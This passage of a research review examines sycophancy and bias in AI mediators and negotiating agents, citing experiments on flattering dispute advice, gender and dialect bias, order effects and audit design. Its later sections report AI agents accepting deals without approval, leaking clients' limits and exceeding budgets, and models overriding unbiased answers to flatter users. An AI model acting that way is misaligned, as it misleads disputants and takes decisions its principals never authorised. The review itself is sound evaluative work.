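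Disputants are especially badly placed to correct sycophancy through their feedback. They rate an answer on the day they read it, but may not learn that their case was weak until a judge rules against them a year later. Someone who asks for a recipe, by contrast, finds out that evening whether it was any good.

### Hearing one side of the story

An adviser to one party usually hears only that party's account of the dispute. Suppose the supplier leaves out an email in which its own driver mentioned damaged boxes. Even a chatbot with no tendency to flatter would overrate the supplier's claim, unless it allowed for possible missing evidence. A decent solicitor would ask the supplier what the customer is likely to say.

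Chatbots are less likely than people to question the account they are given. *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models and found that they accepted the user's framing in 88% of answers to general requests for advice, compared with 60% of human answers. When users made statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time. People in disputes sometimes invite chatbots to accept their framing, as the person with the possible negligence claim in the JUSTICE survey did.

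*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models give way to any new claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. If so, some of this behaviour may have little to do with pleasing anyone. The result for the supplier would be much the same, because the supplier makes nearly every claim in its conversation.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested whether models side with whoever is talking, using conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the point of view of the person at fault. Each model then judged both versions separately. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs. Rates ranged from 15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's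 Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Meta's small Llama-3-8B.

These rates may not reflect sycophancy alone, for two reasons. A model that chose verdicts by coin toss would clear both people in 25% of the pairs, so the lowest rates could reflect inconsistency as much as flattery. A rewritten account may also leave out whatever made its narrator look bad, and clearing both narrators might then be a fair response to what each wrote. But the supplier and the customer also give their own accounts when each consults a chatbot at home, so the result is worrying for disputes whichever explanation is right.

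Most of those models are now well out of date. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in April and May 2026 with four newer models and 1,000 pairs. They also compared each model's consumer app, which the public uses, with its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software.

| Model | Cleared both sides, through the API | Cleared both sides, in the consumer app |
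|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Chance explains little of this. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times in the apps, and 91% of the results came out the same way each time, compared with about 44% expected from coin tosses. They can't say which feature of the apps causes the difference, but they suspect hidden instructions to be warm and supportive.

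Researchers mostly test models through the API, so for three of these four models they would have underestimated the sycophancy a supplier gets when typing into the app. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite pattern, doing far worse through the API than in its own app. It would be sensible for a company that builds an AI mediator on the API to test the finished product.

Even these figures are dated, because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. They also turned extended reasoning off or kept it low wherever they could, and models that reason at length before answering may do better. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model.

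### The same two stories with the labels exchanged

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, removed the problem of differing stories by always showing the model both parties' accounts. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, dirty dishes, inheritances, loans and child custody. Each dispute had a fixed set of facts, which they described in two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view.

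Each prompt contained both paragraphs in full, one labelled "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story". Christian and Mazor asked the model which side it would take if it had to choose, and required a one-word answer, "You" or "Them". They presented each dispute four times, with each party as "me" twice and each story first twice, making 240 prompts in total. Nothing else changed within a dispute, so a model that judged only the content would favour the same party every time.

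They measured the change in logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Subtracting one logit from another gives the logarithm of the odds between the two words, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Call the parties A and B. Let D(me) be the logit for siding with A minus the logit for siding with B when A's story has the label "my side", and let D(them) be the same difference when A's story has the label "their side". The sycophancy score is then:

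score = D(me) − D(them)

A score of zero means the labels made no difference, and a positive score means the model leaned toward whichever party was asking. The average score was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and 9.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

Suppose GPT-4.1 would favour A by about seven to one (2 logits) if it didn't know who was asking, and the average shift of 9.34 logits falls evenly on either side of that. When A asks, the model would favour A by nearly 800 to one. When B asks, it would favour B by about 14 to one, even though the two accounts are the same and B has the weaker case.

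These odds come from a forced choice of a single word, and a full reply would leave room for doubts. Even so, a shift this large is hard to explain as anything other than sycophancy, because only the label and the order changed, and Christian and Mazor averaged out the effect of order.

The main weakness is that both models are now old, and Qwen2.5-7B was small even when it was new. The results of Klem and Peters make it unlikely that the problem had disappeared by spring 2026, but their models were given one side at a time, so the size of the effect of the label alone is unclear in current models. Running the same 60 disputes on current models would be cheap.

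### Asking for an honest answer

Christian and Mazor tried to correct this by telling the models not to flatter the user or lean toward the user's side merely because the user had asked the question. Qwen barely changed. GPT-4.1 swung to an average score of −5.94, which means it now leaned against the user by a factor of about 380 in the odds. Telling it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its original lean toward the user but didn't remove it.

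Christian and Mazor think this happens because a model can't work out what it would have said without the information. People have the same trouble. Once they know how a case ended, they find it very hard to reconstruct what they would have predicted. A model told to avoid favouring the user therefore has to guess how far to correct, and GPT-4.1 overcorrected. A supplier who asks for brutal honesty may get an answer that is more pessimistic but just as unreliable. The supplier may also trust that answer more, because it asked for honesty and heard something unpleasant.

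Other attempts to reduce sycophancy through prompting have also had mixed results. Cheng, Yu and colleagues told models to be less validating where appropriate, and found that the models tended to apply the instruction to every question or to none. Rewriting the user's question in the third person, as though it concerned two strangers, reduced the rate at which GPT-4o told both sides they were not at fault only from 40% to 35%, and had no effect on Llama-70B's rate.

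Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had more success by getting models to consider what the answer would be if the prompt had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero across six models, while plain instructions to avoid it helped moderately and sometimes backfired. They measured how much a model's agreement changed with the wording of a prompt, not how it handled a dispute between two parties. But the supplier can easily apply the same idea by asking the chatbot to assess the claim as if the customer had asked.

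### Consulting a blinded copy

A fresh copy of a model can be used to show how the model would have answered without a particular piece of information, which isn't possible with a person. Christian and Mazor gave a copy the dispute with "my side" and "their side" replaced by random letters, such as Person D and Person Q, and asked it to choose between them. They then showed this answer to the original model, whose prompt still identified which party was the user, and asked for its final decision.

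This worked much better than any of the instructions. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy's answer 79% of the time, and its remaining bias toward the user was far smaller, though still statistically significant. It deferred more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than with the other party (76%). Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model is sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since it had seen an unbiased answer and overrode it. The gap of seven percentage points is weak support for that claim, because the same bias that distorted the first answer could be distorting the second without the model knowing.

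The models were also poor at using the method on their own. When Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for calling a copy of themselves, Qwen almost never used it in the disputes, and both models often sent the copy too little information to judge the case. The good results came from blinded prompts that the researchers prepared.

This is not much of an obstacle for an AI mediator, which already has both accounts. The developer can strip out the labels automatically and use the blinded copy's answer directly, without letting the original model override it. The labels then can't sway the answer, though the model could still react to other things in the text, such as how well each party writes.

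Blinding helps a party-side adviser much less. If the supplier tells only its own story, changing "I" to "Person D" doesn't add the missing driver's email. The copy would probably also guess who was asking, since the story contains only one person's grievances. The supplier needs the customer's account, and the nearest substitute may be to paste in the customer's letters and remove any sign of which party is asking.

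### What flattering advice does to people

A sycophantic answer does no harm if the reader discounts it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether people discount such answers. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, taken from Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

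Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the live chats, people who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than people who got the critical one. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where ratings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher, and willingness to repair was 28% and 21% lower.

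These figures compare flattery with criticism, so they can't show how much flattery adds compared with an adviser that just lays out both sides. In the live chats, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). Some of the gap may therefore come from the second chatbot making people doubt themselves.

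The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less than the critical one did. Participants nonetheless used words like "objective" and "fair" about equally often for both. They rated the flattering one's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, so a developer that followed its users' ratings would keep the flattery.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This is a problem for AI mediators, because a service that presents itself as neutral encourages people to see it as objective. If an AI mediator tells the supplier in a private session that the supplier did nothing wrong, the supplier may well believe it more readily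 than if a friend had said so.

### Preparing for a negotiation

Mediators often speak to each party alone before bringing them together. Bergen and Kraus tested this stage in the roommate experiment in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. Twenty students spent eight to ten minutes with an AI mediator, preparing to negotiate with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Another 18 students did the same with a professional human mediator. Neither group held the negotiation.

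The AI mediator affirmed the students in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human mediators' rate of 18.9%. Students also rated how important each of the three issues was to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with a human. Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that affirmation makes people hold more firmly to their positions. They may be right, and someone who cares a little less about every issue is easier to reach a deal with. But they report no significance test for the difference, and with 38 students it could easily be noise. The human mediators also differed from the AI in many ways other than how often they affirmed people.

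As a safeguard, the system already had a second copy of GPT-4o, the critic, review each message before the student saw it, but the critic rejected only 2.6% of them. Bergen and Kraus argue that flattery builds up across a conversation, so each message can look harmless on its own, which is a reason to monitor whole sessions as well. Another, simpler explanation is that the critic's instructions asked for messages that were "not purely validating" but didn't include an explicit rule to reject purely validating ones until the next version.

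For that version, Bergen and Kraus told the AI mediator to affirm less, challenge vague answers, test whether students' hopes were realistic, and ask questions such as what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. When they also used the stricter critic, affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate, and the critic intervened in 22.2% of messages.

So a developer can reduce affirmation with fairly ordinary changes, but it is unclear whether this also makes parties more flexible. Only 22 students used the revised version, and Bergen and Kraus did not randomly assign students to the old or new version. The results cover affirmation, trust and confidence, but not how firmly the students held their positions. Counting affirming messages is also a crude measure of sycophancy, because the count includes remarks that any good mediator would make.

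### How overconfidence removes the bargaining zone

In the supplier's £10,000 claim, the bargaining zone runs from £3,500 to £6,500 when both sides put the supplier's chance of winning at 50%. Suppose each side then talks to a flattering chatbot, and the supplier's estimate of that chance rises to 70% while the customer's falls to 35%.

The supplier now expects £7,000 from the court, less £1,500 in costs, so it wants at least £5,500. The customer expects to pay £3,500 plus £1,500 in costs, so it will offer at most £5,000. No settlement satisfies both, although nothing about the goods, the contract or the law has changed. If the supplier's true chance of winning is still 50%, going to court leaves each of them £1,500 worse off on average than settling at £5,000.

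A small drop in the supplier's confidence would bring the zone back. If a mediator persuaded the supplier that its chance of winning was 60%, it would accept £4,500, leaving £500 of room for a settlement. A mediator who privately reassured the supplier that it was right to hold firm would make a settlement less likely.

The result is different if only the supplier consults the chatbot. The supplier wants at least £5,500, and the customer, who still puts the odds at 50%, will pay up to £6,500. They can settle, and an even split of that range gives the supplier £6,000 instead of £5,000. Overconfidence can therefore get one side a better settlement, as long as the other side stays realistic. A disputant who gains this way has little reason to complain about a flattering adviser, even though both parties are worse off if they both use one.

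The 70% and 35% are assumptions that none of the experiments above tested. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured whether people felt they were in the right, which is different from expecting to win. A tenant may be sure that the landlord behaved badly and also know that the lease allows it. Many disputants will also consult other sources, as nearly all the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey did. To test the assumptions, researchers would need to ask people on both sides of a dispute to estimate the likely judgment before and after consulting a chatbot, and then let them bargain.

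### The case for some validation

A reasonable reply is that people who feel unheard don't settle. An angry customer who is lectured on the weaknesses of their case may leave and call a lawyer, when they might have stayed to talk if they had felt understood. In Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment, sellers became less negative after messages from the AI mediator. Trust rose significantly, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5, among students who used the more affirming version of Bergen and Kraus's mediator. The rise with the revised version, from 3.00 to 3.41, could have been chance. But the two rises are similar and the groups were small, so these results don't show that cutting affirmation reduces trust. The students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly with the revised version.

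Validation may also help people who underrate their claims. If the supplier wrongly puts its chance of winning at 30%, a chatbot that raises that estimate to 50% has helped it. But the chatbot would also have raised the estimate of a supplier that started at 50%, because its encouragement doesn't depend on the strength of the case. It therefore misleads parties whose estimates were already accurate or too high.

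An AI mediator can keep most of the benefits of validation without being sycophantic. It can tell the supplier that four months is a long time to wait for payment, and ask what the customer would say about the damaged boxes. It can tell the customer that faulty goods are a nuisance for a small business, and ask whether they reported the fault when the boxes arrived. Each party gets some sympathy, along with a question the other side will raise anyway.

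## Bias between the parties

An AI mediator that flatters neither party is still biased if it systematically favours one of them because of a feature that should not matter. One bad proposal doesn't show bias, because a system that errs at random will sometimes hurt the supplier and sometimes the customer.

The law partly determines which features of the parties should affect a mediator's proposal. In many countries, a consumer who buys faulty goods has stronger rights than a business that buys the same goods, so a mediator that proposes more for the consumer is just applying the law. The consumer's accent should not affect the proposal, because it does not change what the supplier owes.

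Bias is harder to judge when one party has less money. Suppose the supplier has to borrow to pay for a trial, which raises its costs from £1,500 to £2,500. Its reservation value falls from £3,500 to £2,500, so a mediator that splits the bargaining zone evenly will propose £4,500 instead of £5,000. The mediator has applied the same rule to both sides, yet the supplier gets £500 less because it is short of cash. This is bias if proposals should be based on what a court would award, but not if they should be based on what each side could get by walking away.

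### Names and gender

Some of the clearest evidence comes from pay negotiations, where the advice includes a number. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for salary targets 80,000 times. They kept the job, qualifications and experience the same and changed only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gaps are small to medium relative to the variation in the answers (0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations).

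The models also advised men and women to ask for different things. In a separate set of 6,000 open-ended questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support came in answers to women, and 61% of mentions of stock options or equity came in answers to men. None of the questions mentioned children. An employee can check a salary target against published pay data, but is unlikely to notice that the chatbot never suggested asking for equity.

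When models judge conduct, they seem to be biased the other way, against men. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 confessions of bad behaviour, each in two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". In one confession, the writer runs a small apiary with a partner and has diverted money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Across ten models, male writers got the full blame more often than female writers, by 23 percentage points in disputes between couples and about 6 points in disputes between colleagues or strangers. The couples' versions also switch the partner's gender, so part of the larger gap may come from sympathy for a female victim. Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers and may have the same bias.

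The direction of the bias is at least consistent with older work. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, swapped names in 29 disagreements between spouses and found that all 13 models tested favoured women. From their scores, GPT-4o sided with the woman in about 60% of the disagreements between a man and a woman.

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on an actual civil dispute, a Czech divorce with children. Each model was asked how to divide the children's time when one parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking, violence or moving the children to Prague without consent. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. Eve and Parent 2 had taken the parental leave and earned less, which could affect the answer whatever their names. To account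 for this, the last column below subtracts the gap between Parent 2 and Parent 1 from the gap between Eve and Adam.

| Average share of time for the parent with the problem | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Gap left for the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 4.7 points |
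| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | −0.1 points |

Llama's apparent preference for Eve disappears once the neutral version is taken into account. Claude's is large but may reflect a recording error. When Eve was violent to her husband, Claude gave her 68% of the time with the children, compared with 30% for Parent 2 in the neutral version. When she controlled the children's contacts, it gave her 60%, compared with 38%. The other parent's shares were therefore 32% and 40%, each within two points of the neutral result, so the experiment may sometimes have recorded the other parent's share as Eve's. This is hard to check because Harašta and colleagues generally kept only the extracted ratios. They also ran no significance tests.

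Researchers in this area have studied race less. Born and colleagues used only stereotypically White names, but Christian and Mazor found that adding race and gender to a scenario shifted GPT-4.1's decision by 3.85 logits on average.

### Who speaks first

A mediator has to read one party's account before the other's. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the order affects which side a model favors in a legal case. They had models write arguments for each side of 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, then asked 20 model configurations to pick the winner. Reversing the order of the parties changed the pick in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning.

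Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs can disagree up to 15% of the time, so the 11% of its verdicts that changed when the order was reversed may not be an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for at most 6% disagreement, but reversing the order changed its verdict in 18% of trials. These were also unusually close cases, and verdicts on an unpaid invoice with no real defence should be much more stable.

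If an AI mediator always reads the claimant's story first, any order effect will consistently help or hurt claimants. The simple remedy is to run the assessment in both orders and treat different results as a sign that the case is close. Fairly recent models still need this check, since *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries changed which one a model preferred in 24% to 53% of comparisons.

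### Dialect, fluency and ideas of a fair compromise

Removing names from a dispute does not hide how each party writes. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English with Standard American English versions that had the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and incoherence. Even when shown one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard versions as more articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

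The gaps mostly grew when the models rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3 they were 52% larger on average, although some Llama models did not show the same growth. This is worrying for mediation because an AI mediator usually considers both parties' accounts together. But the models only rated tweets, and the experiment did not test whether a model that calls a customer incoherent would also offer them less money.

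Part of the problem may come from training, where developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human rater. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models often score text in African American Language below equivalent text in mainstream English.

People writing in a second language face a related disadvantage. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models on 190,911 writing requests and found that less fluent requests got worse answers. Answer quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of fluency on a four-point scale. The effect is small, but a spellchecker won't remove it, because word choice and how the request was organised mattered more than surface mistakes. A tenant who gets slightly weaker help from a chatbot will bring a slightly weaker case to the mediator, which may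 then mark it down again for how it is written.

Models' suggestions also reflect assumptions about what compromise is reasonable. For example, two brothers might inherit a shop that the elder expects to run because of his age, while the younger wants an equal say. If the mediator takes equality as its starting point, it favors the younger brother, unless the law or the will requires equality.

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers meant to reflect ten regional cultures. All 17 chose the Nordic answer most often, 20% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. They chose the Eastern European answer and the Middle Eastern and North African answer about 6% of the time each. However, an OpenAI model wrote all the answers, so the models may have preferred the Nordic ones because they were better written.

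The language of a negotiation can also affect how models bargain. In *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models played a game in which one side proposes how to split 100 units and both get nothing if the other refuses. The average opening offer was 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. The other side accepted 93% of proposals in English and 84% in Gujarati. However, average payoffs in the other languages mostly did not differ significantly from those in English. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), simulated buyers and sellers reached agreement in 52.5% of negotiations in English and 77.3% in Korean.

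Neither result shows bias toward one party in a dispute, because both sides use the same language. But a court that offered AI mediation in two languages might find that speakers of one language settle far more often than speakers of the other, for reasons unrelated to their cases.

### A large test on criminal sentencing

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested far more features, though in criminal law. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The 65 details they varied had 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions of the facts. They tested 16 models as sentencing judges, 15 of them in the main analysis, and calculated three measures.

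Inconsistency, meaning how often the sentence changes at all when the label changes, averaged more than 15%, even with the models on their least random setting.

Bias means that the changes run in a consistent direction. For each label, Hu and colleagues compared the sentences for different versions of the same judgment. They used one value of each label as the reference, which left 96 comparisons per model. Chance alone would produce about ten results with a p-value below 0.1, and 14 of the 15 models had significantly more than that.

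Imbalanced inaccuracy is a difference between groups in how far the model's sentences are from the ones judges gave. If judges gave both men and women 150 months, a model that gives men 100 and women 200 is biased but equally inaccurate for both. A party could use this measure to learn whether a system is less reliable for people like them, even if it isn't biased against them. Fourteen of the 15 models also failed on this measure.

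This test had the models judge cases rather than mediate them, and a defendant can't refuse a sentence the way a party can refuse a settlement. The models also did this badly, missing the real sentence by about 65 months on average. The size and direction of these biases therefore tell us little about civil disputes, such as one over an invoice.

The same method can be applied to AI mediators, as can the idea of testing procedural details, such as whether a party has a lawyer. Worryingly, the models whose sentences came closest to the courts' actual sentences showed more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' prejudices. A developer who trains an AI mediator on past settlements could have the same problem. If insurers have paid less to claimants without lawyers, the model that best predicts settlements will propose less for them.

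### How to audit an AI mediator

A regulator can test whether an AI mediator favours fluent writers by running a swap test on many real disputes. Each dispute has two versions. In the first, the claimant writes fluently and the defendant doesn't, and in the second, they swap styles. The regulator subtracts the payment recommended in the second version from the payment recommended in the first. If style makes no difference, the results should average zero.

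The rewriting should not also change how formal or profane the text is. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that collections of dialect text can differ in both, so an audit may measure a reaction to swearing rather than to dialect. The regulator should also run each version twice, once with each party first, so that the order doesn't distort the result.

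The number of disputes it needs depends on how much the single differences vary. Let s be their standard deviation and t the average tilt the regulator wants to be able to find. The number of pairs is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / t)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a true tilt of size t. With s = £1,500 and t = £400, n is 10.5 squared, or about 110 pairs. The average would then have a standard error of £143, so the regulator would report a tilt if the average were more than £280 from zero. To have the same chance of finding a tilt of £200, it would need about 440 pairs.

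The pairs should come from different disputes, because running one divorce 110 times would show precisely how the system treats that divorce but little about how it treats other disputes.

A single disputant cannot detect the bias, because even if they saw both versions of their own dispute, a difference of £400 would be well within the normal variation. Acceptance rates don't reveal it either. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 93.0% of men and 91.8% of women accepted a proposal written by a model, whichever group the terms favoured.

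### When the average is zero

An audit can find no average bias in a system that is badly biased in individual cases. Suppose a mediator moves £600 toward men in every pay dispute and £600 toward women in every dispute about children. If the audit contains equal numbers of each, the average is zero, although gender affected every case. The results on pay advice and on blame make this pattern quite plausible. A similar pattern appeared with order in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning chose the first party 49.6% of the time, but reversing the order changed the winner in 27% of trials.

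Kondapally and colleagues deal with this by ignoring the direction of each difference:

gap = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

Here each d is the difference within one pair. Biases in opposite directions no longer cancel out, but random noise no longer cancels out either. If the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1,500, the gap will be about £1,200 even when there is no bias. The regulator therefore has to run the same version of each dispute twice and check whether swapping the styles produces a larger gap than rerunning the dispute unchanged.

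It should also decide before seeing the results which types of dispute to examine, and collect enough of each. Finding a £400 tilt separately in pay, housing and family disputes would take about 110 pairs for each type, assuming the same variation.

### Businesses that use the service again and again

A retailer that sends 10,000 complaints a year through the same AI mediator can test which arguments lead to lower settlements, which a customer with one dispute can't do. Suppose it uses one opening statement in half the disputes and a different one in the other half, without the customers knowing. If settlements have a standard deviation of £1,500 and one statement lowers them by an average of £100, about 3,500 disputes with each statement would be enough to detect the difference. The retailer would reach that number within nine months. Using the better statement every time would then save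 it about £1 million a year compared with using the other.

The retailer can also learn which evidence influences the mediator, and settle early when a customer has it. All of this can happen without the mediator favouring businesses, as long as its proposals depend on how each side presents its case. Suttle and Lillis found that they might. When they matched the arguments of the most and least persuasive models against each other, the more persuasive model won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge, even though both models argued both sides of the same cases.

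Bias can also come from who pays for the service. If the retailer chooses the mediation provider and can replace it next year, a provider whose system proposes £100 less for customers is more likely to keep the contract. This can happen without anyone asking for it, if the provider simply keeps whichever version of its system the client prefers. Charging both sides the same fee, as Simply Resolved does, removes the most obvious incentive, but a business that brings thousands of disputes is still a more valuable client than a person who brings one.

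These are arguments from incentives, and the experiments above don't measure how much either advantage is worth in AI mediation. There is also some pressure the other way. A retailer wants customers to trust its complaints service, and customers can get help from an adviser that has seen many similar disputes. Garfield AI, with more than 600 claims behind it, is in a much better position than a freelancer suing a client for the first time. An audit could test for a repeat-user advantage by exchanging the two sides' writing, so that the customer's case arrives in the retailer's polished prose. (A retailer may gain a further advantage if it has the better negotiating agent.)

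### Are human mediators any better?

Human mediators are biased too, and a party who rejects a slightly biased AI may get a more biased person instead. The models presumably learned many of their prejudices from human writing.

A fair comparison would give professional mediators and the AI the same disputes, with the same features swapped between the parties, and compare the terms they propose. The mediators would be harder to test because they would notice if they saw both versions of a dispute, so each should see only one. If their proposals varied by £1,500, detecting a £400 bias would take about 220 proposals for each version, or 440 in total, compared with 110 pairs for the AI. The mediators would also need to believe the disputes were real, because people who know their bias is being studied tend to behave better.

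None of the studies above shows whether AI mediators are more or less biased than human ones. Hu and colleagues come closest, since they had the real judges' sentences, and they report that the models' biases tend to match those that earlier research found in courts. But the real judges saw only one version of each case, so the data can't show whether the judges or the models were more biased. Court statistics are even weaker evidence. Harašta and colleagues note that Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012, but this doesn't show how a judge would have treated the same family with the parents' roles exchanged.

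Even if an AI mediator were as biased as human mediators are on average, the effects could differ. Five hundred human mediators have different prejudices, some of which will partly offset others. A single AI mediator handling all their disputes would apply the same bias every time, and a group it disfavours could not avoid it by asking for a different mediator. But its developer can test it on 110 pairs of disputes in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update, which would be impossible with a human mediator.

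## Negotiating agents: unequal skill, false statements and exceeded instructions

A negotiating agent works for one party and owes that party loyalty, so the tests for neutrality don't apply to it. In the supplier's dispute, a mediator that always proposed £5,900 would be biased, but an agent that got the supplier £5,900 would be doing its job well. An agent can still represent its party badly, by taking poor terms, giving away secrets or agreeing to things the party never approved. It can also harm the other side, mainly by deceiving them.

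American agency law sets duties for people who act on behalf of others, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) applies five of them to AI agents. The agent must act for its party's benefit, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. Most tests of AI negotiators measure only how often they reach a deal and on what terms, so an agent could score well while breaking several of these duties.

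### Staying within authority

An agent's authority is what its party has permitted it to agree to. Suppose the customer tells its agent to accept anything up to £5,000, ask before accepting anything between £5,000 and £6,500, and refuse anything higher. If the agent accepts £5,400 without asking, it has exceeded its authority, even though the customer would rather pay that than go to court. If it accepts £4,900 when the supplier would have taken £4,000, it has stayed within its authority but bargained poorly.

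Limits on money also leave a lot out. If the agent gets the price down to £4,500 by promising that the customer will delete a bad review, it has probably exceeded its authority too, because the customer never mentioned the review. (Whether the customer is bound by such a deal is a separate legal question.)

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on negotiations with a similar set of limits. The agents mostly acted for individuals against institutions such as refund desks, insurers, hospital billing departments and landlords. The other side followed fixed rules. A simulated client answered requests for approval and, in 30% of the situations, tightened its limit partway through. An agent succeeded only if it made a permitted deal, or made no deal when none was possible, without being disloyal, exceeding its authority or breaching confidentiality.

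The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had a success rate of 75%, and the four weakest had rates of 6% to 8%. A simple rule-following program succeeded 92% of the time, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Across all models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. Agents accepted a deal without the required approval, or shared a protected document without asking, in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. After a client tightened its limit, 13% of agreements met only the old limit.

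Many models were worse at keeping the client's limit secret than at staying within it. They revealed it to the other side in anywhere from 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one, Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked an internet company for a $165 credit, said in the same sentence that its client would settle for $145, and got $145. The customer's agent would do the same damage by revealing that the customer will pay up to £6,500, because the supplier would then have little reason to accept less. Liu programmed the other side to exploit every disclosure, but notes that today's models often don't, so the loss in practice may be smaller.

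Unauthorised agreements are easier to prevent than leaks. Liu gave one model a separate program that checked every binding step, which removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not prevent leaks. Adding a checklist of duties to the model's instructions made no significant difference to its success rate. A developer should therefore block acceptances above £5,000 in ordinary code rather than rely on the model to follow the rule. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and kept extended reasoning off or low, so better agents may already make fewer of these mistakes.

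Models have also broken simpler limits, such as a fixed budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and property, with one agent buying on a fixed budget and another selling. The buyers went over budget at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. They did so only when the budget was below the list price, including some cases where it was below the seller's cost and the buyer should have walked away.

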